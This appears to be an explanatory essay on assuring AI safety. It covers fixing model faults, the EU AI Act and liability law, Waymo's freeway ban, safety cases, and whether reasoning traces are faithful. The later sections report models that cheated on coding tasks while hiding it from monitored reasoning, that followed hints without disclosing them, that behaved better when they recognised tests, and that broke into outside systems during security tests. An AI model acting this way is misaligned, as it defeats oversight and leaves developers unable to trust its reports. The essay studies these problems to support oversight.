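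In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the "Nerdy" personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often although it never had the "Nerdy" personality. As a workaround, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex not to talk about goblins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

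The instruction was a sensible fix for an annoying habit in a finished model, but it would be a poor fix for a dangerous one, because the tendency remains in the model and may return wherever the instruction is missing. A developer can check whether the tendency remains by removing the instruction and rerunning the tests.

### Faults that debugging misses or finds too late

Debugging usually begins when someone notices a symptom, so a fault that nobody looks for can stay in a system for years. Monitoring a model's internal features might help find such faults. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. But they already knew which feature to watch, and they note that finding an unknown fault would be harder.

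By searching training data, researchers have found at least one habit that no one had planted in a model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of the data for Tulu-3, an openly available language model. Mathematical questions in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct". The phrase is harmless, but the search shows that these tools can find patterns outside experiments with planted faults.

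Checking the training data doesn't guarantee a sound model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found in small models that bad data with little effect by itself can create a hidden fault once a developer adds contrasting clean data. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as each dataset used to train it.

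Other faults are discovered only after they have done damage. For example, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's search found break-ins by models during four security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Knowing the common source makes it easier to prevent more break-ins, but the models had already entered other people's systems.

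The benefit of a late repair depends on how many copies of the system are in use and how quickly the repair reaches them. If the X-ray company has sold its network to 50 hospitals, all 50 have the same fault, including those where nobody has noticed it. The doctors who reported the missed cases can't retrain the network, and the company can't protect patients at the other 49 hospitals unless it tells those hospitals about the fault and they install the new version.

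The repair comes too late to prevent the old network from wrongly clearing patients, but hospitals that kept the images can run the repaired network on them and call back the people it flags. Among every 1,000 patients with pneumonia whose images had no mark, the old network missed 400. The new one would find about 280 of them if it still detects every case that the old one did. It would also flag some healthy people. Because pneumonia develops quickly, the hospitals would have to call patients back within days.

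## Legal compliance and what it adds to safety

The X-ray company in the last example may prefer not to tell the other 49 hospitals about the fault, because it could lose customers. A law requiring the company to report the fault removes that choice. Legal compliance, which means that a system and those who build and use it follow the applicable law, can therefore prevent harm that better engineering alone would not.

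Law can also require particular practices, such as testing a system before selling it. It can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful even where no rule specifies exactly what they must do. Explainability matters most for the duties to inform, since a disclosure is of little use to a hospital or a court that can't understand it.

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on required practices and duties to inform, backed by fines. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

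### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as scoring loan applicants or choosing whom to hire. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must be assessed by an outside body under an EU product law listed in Annex I.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for both groups through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The duties had been due to begin on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late.

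| System | How the Act treats it | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan-scoring program | A use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| A hospital's drug pump or X-ray network | A medical device, covered by Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| A forklift that brakes for people | Machinery, moved in 2026 to Section B of Annex I | Matching rules in machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
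| An airport's luggage scanner | Aviation security equipment, covered by Section B | Through aviation rules, with no fixed date |

Few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent health and safety requirements into the EU's machinery law. The forklift driver Ståhl and Romani imagined should therefore end up with similar protection, but how similar depends on how the Commission words those requirements.

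The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", using what the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls a "safety-focused test". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety doesn't count. But a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose, so a company can't escape the duties just by describing its product as a convenience. For example, a program that dims the drug pump's screen at night so that the patient can sleep is a safety component if a fault in it could black out the alarm.

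The exemption for systems already on the market is a bigger gap. It lasts until a system's design changes significantly, and a single sale secures it for a whole type and model. If the X-ray company sells one copy of its network before August 2028, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new duties. But retraining the network to ignore the hospital's mark might count as a significant change and make all those duties apply. The exemption therefore gives the company a reason not to fix a fault, although medical device law still requires it to deal with known dangers.

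### What providers must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main duties of providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the changes marked. The table below shows how these duties apply to the X-ray network.

| Article | Duty | For the X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
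| 9 | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing foreseeable risks | Consider what happens at hospitals with different machines |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Collect images from more than one hospital |
| 11 | Write documentation that demonstrates compliance | Record how the company trained and tested the network |
| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Store a record of each result |
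| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to use properly | State the accuracy and what could lower it |
| 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | Let a doctor overrule a result |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently throughout the network's life |

Article 9 follows the order that ISO/IEC recommends to designers, with safer design first and information and training last. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure and doesn't say who decides, so the provider makes the first judgment. The provider must also test the system against thresholds defined beforehand, which it normally chooses itself. The X-ray company's specification of 90% accuracy was such a threshold, and the network met it.

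Whether these duties would have prevented the fault depends on how a company interprets them. Article 10 requires the data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A company that took this seriously would have collected images from several hospitals, and the network could not have relied so heavily on one hospital's printed letter. But another company might check that its patients matched the national population in age and sex, conclude in good faith that the data were representative, and document this carefully. Its file would be complete, but its network would still miss 40% of pneumonia cases at the second hospital. An assessor who read only the file would have little chance of noticing the problem.

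The standard of care under the Act can rise, because Article 8 ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". As methods for finding false clues improve, a company that doesn't use them will find it harder to argue that it did enough.

### What Articles 13 and 14 require people to understand

Article 13 concerns the deployer, here the hospital. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks.

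A doctor can interpret a network's alarm properly without knowing what inside the network caused it. The repaired X-ray network detects 88% of pneumonia cases and raises false alarms for 8% of other patients. In a ward where one patient in ten has pneumonia, 1,000 patients would produce 88 correct alarms and 72 false ones, so an alarm is right 55% of the time. In a clinic where only one patient in 50 has it, an alarm is right about 18% of the time. To work this out, the doctor needs both the company's test results and her own hospital's figures for how common pneumonia is.

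Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. It requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose network produces heat maps must therefore say so, but the requirement doesn't apply if the network has no means of explaining its output.

Article 14 concerns the individual people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

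- understand its relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Neither article explicitly requires anyone to understand how the network gets from an image to an answer, so an opaque model can comply. But the phrase "relevant limitations" could require more than it first appears to. A doctor who doesn't know that the network responds to a printed letter is unaware of its most important limitation, and the company can't tell her until it has discovered this. On this reading, complying with the Act requires explanation methods mainly in the company's laboratory, where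 engineers use them to find out what belongs in the instructions, and the doctor may never need to see a heat map.

Compliance with Article 14 is hard to check because an inspector can test a stop button but not whether a doctor is aware of her own tendency to trust machines. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such requirements. The earlier experiments on wrong advice suggest why this matters, since a warning in the instructions would satisfy an inspector more readily than it would change what a doctor does.

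Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they often rely on coarse notions of what an explanation is. One likely reason is that researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation valid. Nannini and colleagues warn that ambiguous terms give providers a lot of discretion, which companies could use to appear responsible without changing much.

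However, more specific wording could have made things worse. If, in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, legislators had required a heat map with every medical image, companies would now have to supply explanations that can highlight a harmless tag and miss a real fault. A law that states what people must be able to do can outlast any particular method, provided someone works out how to test whether they can do it.

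### How a technical standard becomes evidence of compliance

Companies are supposed to get the missing detail from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that this presumption applies only once the standard is published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Before publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

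With the presumption, the company no longer has to devise its own way of demonstrating compliance. For some products, it can also avoid an outside assessment if the product law allows this and the company has applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The presumption doesn't prove that a system is safe, and an authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

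The standards are late. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, with delivery then projected for the second half of that year. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies leading the work, have published the first one. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The standard can help a company carry out tests on time and follow up complaints, but it doesn't specify how many hospitals the X-ray company's images should come from.

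To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation are held over to its next version. The first version could therefore create a legal presumption while experts' objections to it remain unanswered, unless the Commission raises them in its review.

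The public also has an interest in who writes these documents, because the documents largely determine what "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate" means in practice. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

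### What deployers must do

A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system has its own duties alongside the company's, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data suit the system's purpose. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

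Articles 20 and 26 also make it much more likely that the other 49 hospitals will learn of a danger that one hospital discovers. Under Article 26, if doctors at the second hospital have reason to think the network is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using it and tell both the company and the authority without undue delay. The authority can then find out who else has bought it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, disable or withdraw it and inform deployers.

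Deployers must keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is probably long enough to investigate a missed case of pneumonia, which becomes obvious within days. But a tumour that a network overlooked might not be found for two years, so a cancer clinic that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the record investigators would need.

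*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that deployers often regard their legal duties as the vendor's job and can't show how they use and monitor their systems. The article gives one adviser's impressions of clients and was written before the EU postponed the deadline, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

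### Explaining a refused loan

Article 86 gives some affected parties a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer relies on a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

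BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it. This is a good argument for a right to explanation, but it concerns fairness and appeal, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish from preventing harm. Someone refused a loan can use the explanation to challenge the decision, but can't repair the system that made it. The right may still prevent harm indirectly if many applicants compare their explanations and discover that the bank's program makes the same mistake about all of them.

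The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't cover the drug pump or the X-ray network, because these are high-risk under Annex I. It also excludes the safety components of critical infrastructure, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The right therefore leaves out many of the systems most likely to cause physical harm. It does cover systems that rank emergency calls, which Annex III includes, so someone whose ambulance came late could ask what part the system played.

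It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment didn't change that. But the EU postponed the part of the Act containing the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system before December 2027.

Many applicants already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice clarified what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an unfavorable automated credit assessment.

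The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

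The words "actually applied" in effect mean that the explanation must be faithful. A bank would not meet this requirement by asking a chatbot to write a plausible reason for each refusal. A counterfactual explanation suits the ruling well because a court can check it by rerunning the same program with a higher income and seeing whether the result changes.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that the article may have little practical effect beside the GDPR. It mainly helps when a person makes the final decision with help from a high-risk system, because the GDPR right mostly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

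### Liability and the problem of proof

A patient injured by the drug pump has to rely on liability law, which deters carelessness better when more victims can prove their claims. Suppose a fault in the pump injures ten patients a year, causing €300,000 of harm to each, or €3 million in total. Repairing the fault would cost the manufacturer €1 million. If one victim in five can prove her claim, the manufacturer expects to pay €600,000 a year, so it saves money in the first year by not making the repair. If half of them can, it expects to pay €1.5 million a year, so the repair is cheaper.

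The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for the patient to prove her claim. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but she must still prove that the pump was defective and that the defect injured her. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand.

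The court must presume that the pump was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the pump breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury.

It can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

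These rules give a manufacturer a reason to understand its own product. If it can't explain why the pump raised the dose, it will struggle to rebut a presumption that the pump was defective. But a claimant would ask to see any record of a known fault, so some manufacturers may prefer not to investigate too closely. The presumption that applies when a company withholds evidence doesn't solve this, because a manufacturer that never investigated has no findings to withhold.

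Under the directive, a breach of the AI Act's duties can also count as evidence of a defect. Because of the postponement, Article 9 won't yet apply to the pump in 2027, so a patient injured that year would have to rely on the rules for medical devices. Compliance is not a general defence, since a court can find that a pump met every requirement and was still less safe than people were entitled to expect.

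### Promises and state laws in the United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, discusses the White House Accord, a set of such commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

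Keeping a voluntary commitment isn't legal compliance, although it may come to have legal effects. If most large developers employ safety teams and auditors, a court hearing a negligence claim could decide that a reasonable developer would do the same. Until courts do so, companies' main reasons to keep their commitments are to protect their reputations and keep the government's goodwill.

Several states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the duty to publish safety frameworks, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious risks. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January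 2027.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in effect since 1 January 2026, instead prohibits people from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The X-ray company intended none of these things, so the law would hardly apply to its network. Laws about intent can stop deliberate abuse, but most of the faults described so far were accidents.

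### Waymo and the limits of an average

A system can also be much safer than the alternative and still break the rules. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

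An injury rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles reveals little about rare situations. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so an error that occurs once in a million rides would happen about every two weeks and barely affect the rate. Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake. A careless human driver might miss the cones and enter a closed road while other drivers notice them, but in a fleet, one car after another can miss the cones and drive towards the road workers.

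The ban could still lead to deaths if people who would have taken a Waymo drive themselves instead. How many depends on whether the 82% figure holds on freeways, and an average over all the company's driving can't show that. California let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most people would benefit from the lower crash rate, and restricted them where they had shown a specific fault. That seems a reasonable response to a hazard nobody had yet measured, as long as the state lifts the ban once Waymo can show that its cars obey closures and police.

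The case also shows why a regulator shouldn't wait for injuries. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them without a fix. A recall issued before a fix exists still warns people of a danger. Similarly, Article 26 would require the hospital to report a dangerous network before anyone knew why it failed.

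### Safety or paperwork?

Critics of the AI Act, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, consider its demands on high-risk systems excessive. Raposo also considers the changes of July 2026 mostly cosmetic because they postponed the problem without fixing it. EU legislators conceded part of the criticism, stating in the amending regulation that delays in standards and in national authorities' preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. A small company that spends money and staff time on documents has less of both for tests at another hospital.

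Some evidence from a narrower law supports the critics. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from 13. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool falls under it. The AI Act carries a similar risk wherever the provider is the first to judge whether its system is high-risk.

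Safety rules can reduce harm when someone enforces them. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Because the selection was random, the inspections probably caused the difference. But the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines, which are much easier to recognise than a neural network that has learned to rely on the wrong clue.

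The contrast between the two studies suggests that a duty's effect depends heavily on whether an outsider examines the regulated thing itself. Under the AI Act, an outside body usually assesses a medical device such as the pump, whereas the provider of a loan-scoring program can assess its own compliance. If the outside body tested the X-ray network on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, it could find a fault that appeared in none of the documents. If it only checked that the company had a data policy, the critics would be right about that assessment. Nobody can yet measure which kind of assessment is more common under the Act, because its high-risk duties haven't begun.

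## Explanations as evidence that a safety standard is met

A hospital considering buying the repaired X-ray network needs a reason to believe that it is now safe. The company could send its test results, heat maps and training records, but it would also have to explain why this evidence shows that the network is safe. Companies in several dangerous industries give this explanation in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced it.

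### Claims, arguments and doubts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. For the X-ray network, the objective might be to find at least 85% of pneumonia cases at every hospital that uses it. The scope might be adult patients. The evidence is that the network found 88% of cases in the company's tests, whether or not the X-rays had the printed mark. The argument is that the network did badly at the second hospital because it relied on the mark, and that it no longer relies on the mark, so it should do as well at other hospitals as it did in the tests.

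Without the argument, the evidence covers only the images the company already has. Critics should also look for weaknesses in the argument. Safety engineers call a doubt about the argument a defeater. If the doubt is whether the network still recognises the first hospital by the contrast of its images, the company can test the network at a third hospital or narrow the scope to hospitals with similar machines. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so an unanswered doubt counts against the company.

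Explanations can help with this kind of doubt. Test results show how often a network is right, while an explanation may show whether it is right for reasons that will still hold at another hospital.

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics, including Leveson, say that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review.

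### A network that advises on removing a breathing tube

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, provide the fullest early example of explanations in a safety case. Their neural network advises intensive care doctors when a patient on a ventilator is ready to breathe without it. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long leaves the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction must be timely.

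The researchers first compared six types of model by the chance that each ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who isn't. They chose a convolutional neural network, which scored 0.923, meaning that it puts about 8 in every 100 such pairs of patients in the wrong order. Logistic regression, the best of the models that people can read directly, scored 0.827, or about 17 wrong in every 100. Jia and colleagues would prefer a readable model if it performed about as well, so their safety argument includes this comparison to justify using an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

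They then had to decide which patients to train it on. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Their doctors may have removed it too early, in which case a network trained on their records could learn to make the same mistake. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

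To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case counted slightly more. The influence of a training case *z* on a test case *t* is

−∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the network's error on a case, and ∇L measures how that error responds to a small change in each parameter. H describes how the error over all the training cases curves as the parameters change. The result is negative if both cases push the parameters in the same direction, meaning the training case reduces the error on the test case. If they push in opposite directions, the training case increases that error.

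Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again. Among the most influential cases of this kind, more were harmful than helpful, so the researchers left the whole group out. The evidence is thin because it concerns a single test patient, and the other 12 harmful cases were patients of other kinds. But it gives reviewers a recorded reason for the decision, which they can question.

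The next step was to check what the trained network relied on. The DeepLIFT method compares the network's internal activity for a real patient with its activity for a reference input, and divides the difference among the patient's features. On average, the most important features were how sedated the patient was, how much oxygen the ventilator supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and it broadly matched a published checklist for removing the breathing tube.

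One of these features, the ventilator's mode, deserves more suspicion than its rank implies. Doctors choose the mode, and some modes don't suit a patient who is starting to breathe for herself, so a doctor who already expects to remove the tube may change the mode first. The network's predictions could then partly reflect what doctors had already decided, and a clinician would find the ranking just as plausible.

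Finally, Jia and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to test robustness. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means that the patient should stay on the ventilator. A program called DiCE searched for similar patients who would score below 0.5. It found three, two of whom differed from her in only five features, including a successful breathing trial and a lower pressure setting. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change to reverse the prediction, so it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. The examples prove that five changes are enough, but DiCE doesn't try every combination, so four might be enough too.

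The resulting safety argument looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are suitable | Not covered in this case | Undeveloped |
| The choice of model is reasonable | Comparison of six types of model | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training cases | Partly supported |
| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | Not covered in this case | Undeveloped |
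| The network performs well | Its score of 0.923 | Supported |
| It relies on medically valid features | Ranking of features, reviewed by clinicians | Supported |
| It is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more patients |

Explanations supply the evidence for three of the seven claims. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". The network would probably also need clinical trials before anyone used it on patients. Another reason is that an explanation describes what a model does, and a person has to judge whether the model should do it. For example, the ranking shows that gender hardly affects the network's output, but a doctor has to confirm that this is appropriate.

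Later work has given explanations a more formal place in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence. One is mechanistic evidence, and the others include experiments, expert judgement and data from real use. The paper applies its approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

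### When an explanation counts as evidence

A sensible-looking ranking is reassuring only if a faulty network would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a hospital can choose among 100 networks, 20 of which are faulty because they rely on a misleading clue. An explanation method produces a sensible-looking ranking for 76 of the 80 sound networks. If it also does so for 12 of the 20 faulty ones, a network with a sensible-looking ranking still has a 14% chance of being faulty (12 out of 88), which is not much better than the 20% chance without any explanation. If it does so for only 2 of the faulty ones, the chance falls to less than 3% (2 out of 78).

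The value of an explanation as evidence therefore depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it reports what actually produced the output. Researchers have several ways to test this in post hoc methods:

- They change the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when they change other features. The engineer who erased the hospital's mark was doing this. A drawback is that the altered input may resemble no real patient, and the network may react to its strangeness.
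- They scramble the network's parameters and run the explanation method again. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't have reflected what the network learned.
- When a method explains a network by imitating it with a simpler model, as LIME does, they check how often the two give the same answers on similar cases.

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether the explanation reveals it, as in the experiments with birds, dogs and X-rays described earlier.

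These tests don't always favour the same methods. Jia and colleagues cite one evaluation in which plain gradients and Grad-CAM, two ways of making heat maps, both passed a scrambling test. In another, which used different measures, Grad-CAM was among the most reliable methods and plain gradients did not stand out. A company that can choose both its test and its explanation method could pick a combination that gives a favourable result. Jia and colleagues want researchers to agree on measures. Their own safety argument includes the reasons for choosing each method, so a reviewer can object to the choice.

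Rudin has argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a network with its explanation, but it matters less in a safety case that makes narrow claims. If the company claims only that age has almost no effect on the weaning network's predictions, it can change the ages of thousands of patients in the data and see whether the predictions change. The explanation suggested this test and doesn't have to be right about everything else.

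### What models write about their own reasoning

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer could be strong evidence for a safety case if it is faithful to how they reach the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. Of the six kinds of hint, one was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another presented the answer as information that someone had obtained without authorisation.

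When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. It learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

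However, a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is hard. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It points out that on a long enough task, a model has to use its written text as working memory, as a person uses paper for long multiplication. A complicated plan to do harm would then probably show up in the text.

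They call this opportunity fragile because developers could destroy it without meaning to. If training rewards only the final answer, the text may gradually become unreadable. Developers might also train models to write reasoning that looks good, or adopt designs that reason without text. They therefore recommend that developers measure how well people or programs can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

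Experiments support at least one of these worries. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) reports a more encouraging result, that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length.

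Researchers found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning down, which suggests that written reasoning still differed from actual reasoning in 2026.

For a safety case, written reasoning is therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a model writes that it will disable a monitor, the developer has a good reason to withhold it, even if only a quarter of such plans appear in the text. Harmless-looking text supports a claim of safety only weakly, unless the task was too hard for the model to do without written reasoning. The developer should also state whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning. If it did, the text may look harmless because training rewarded harmless-looking text.

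### Internal evidence before a release

Leading developers publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Most of the safety evidence in these cards comes from observing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what interpretability can add to that evidence.

The model behaved better than its predecessors in tests, but it also often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching. More tests of the same kind could not show whether this was the reason, because a model that behaves well only in tests would also pass them.

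Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them while the model worked through the same scenarios. The model misbehaved more often in some cases, but it still generally did no worse than earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested seemed to explain only part of its good behaviour. For a safety case, the experiment helped resolve a doubt that behavioural tests had left open.

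But the result depends on whether the researchers found the right patterns. If the model also represented "this is a test" in a way they missed, suppressing the rest would leave some of its awareness intact, and the result would look too reassuring. The tool that researchers used on Opus 4.8 has the same limitation, because it may find no unwritten reasoning even when there is some.

Developers can also find that a model doesn't meet their standard. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't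 Quite Meet the Bar'*).

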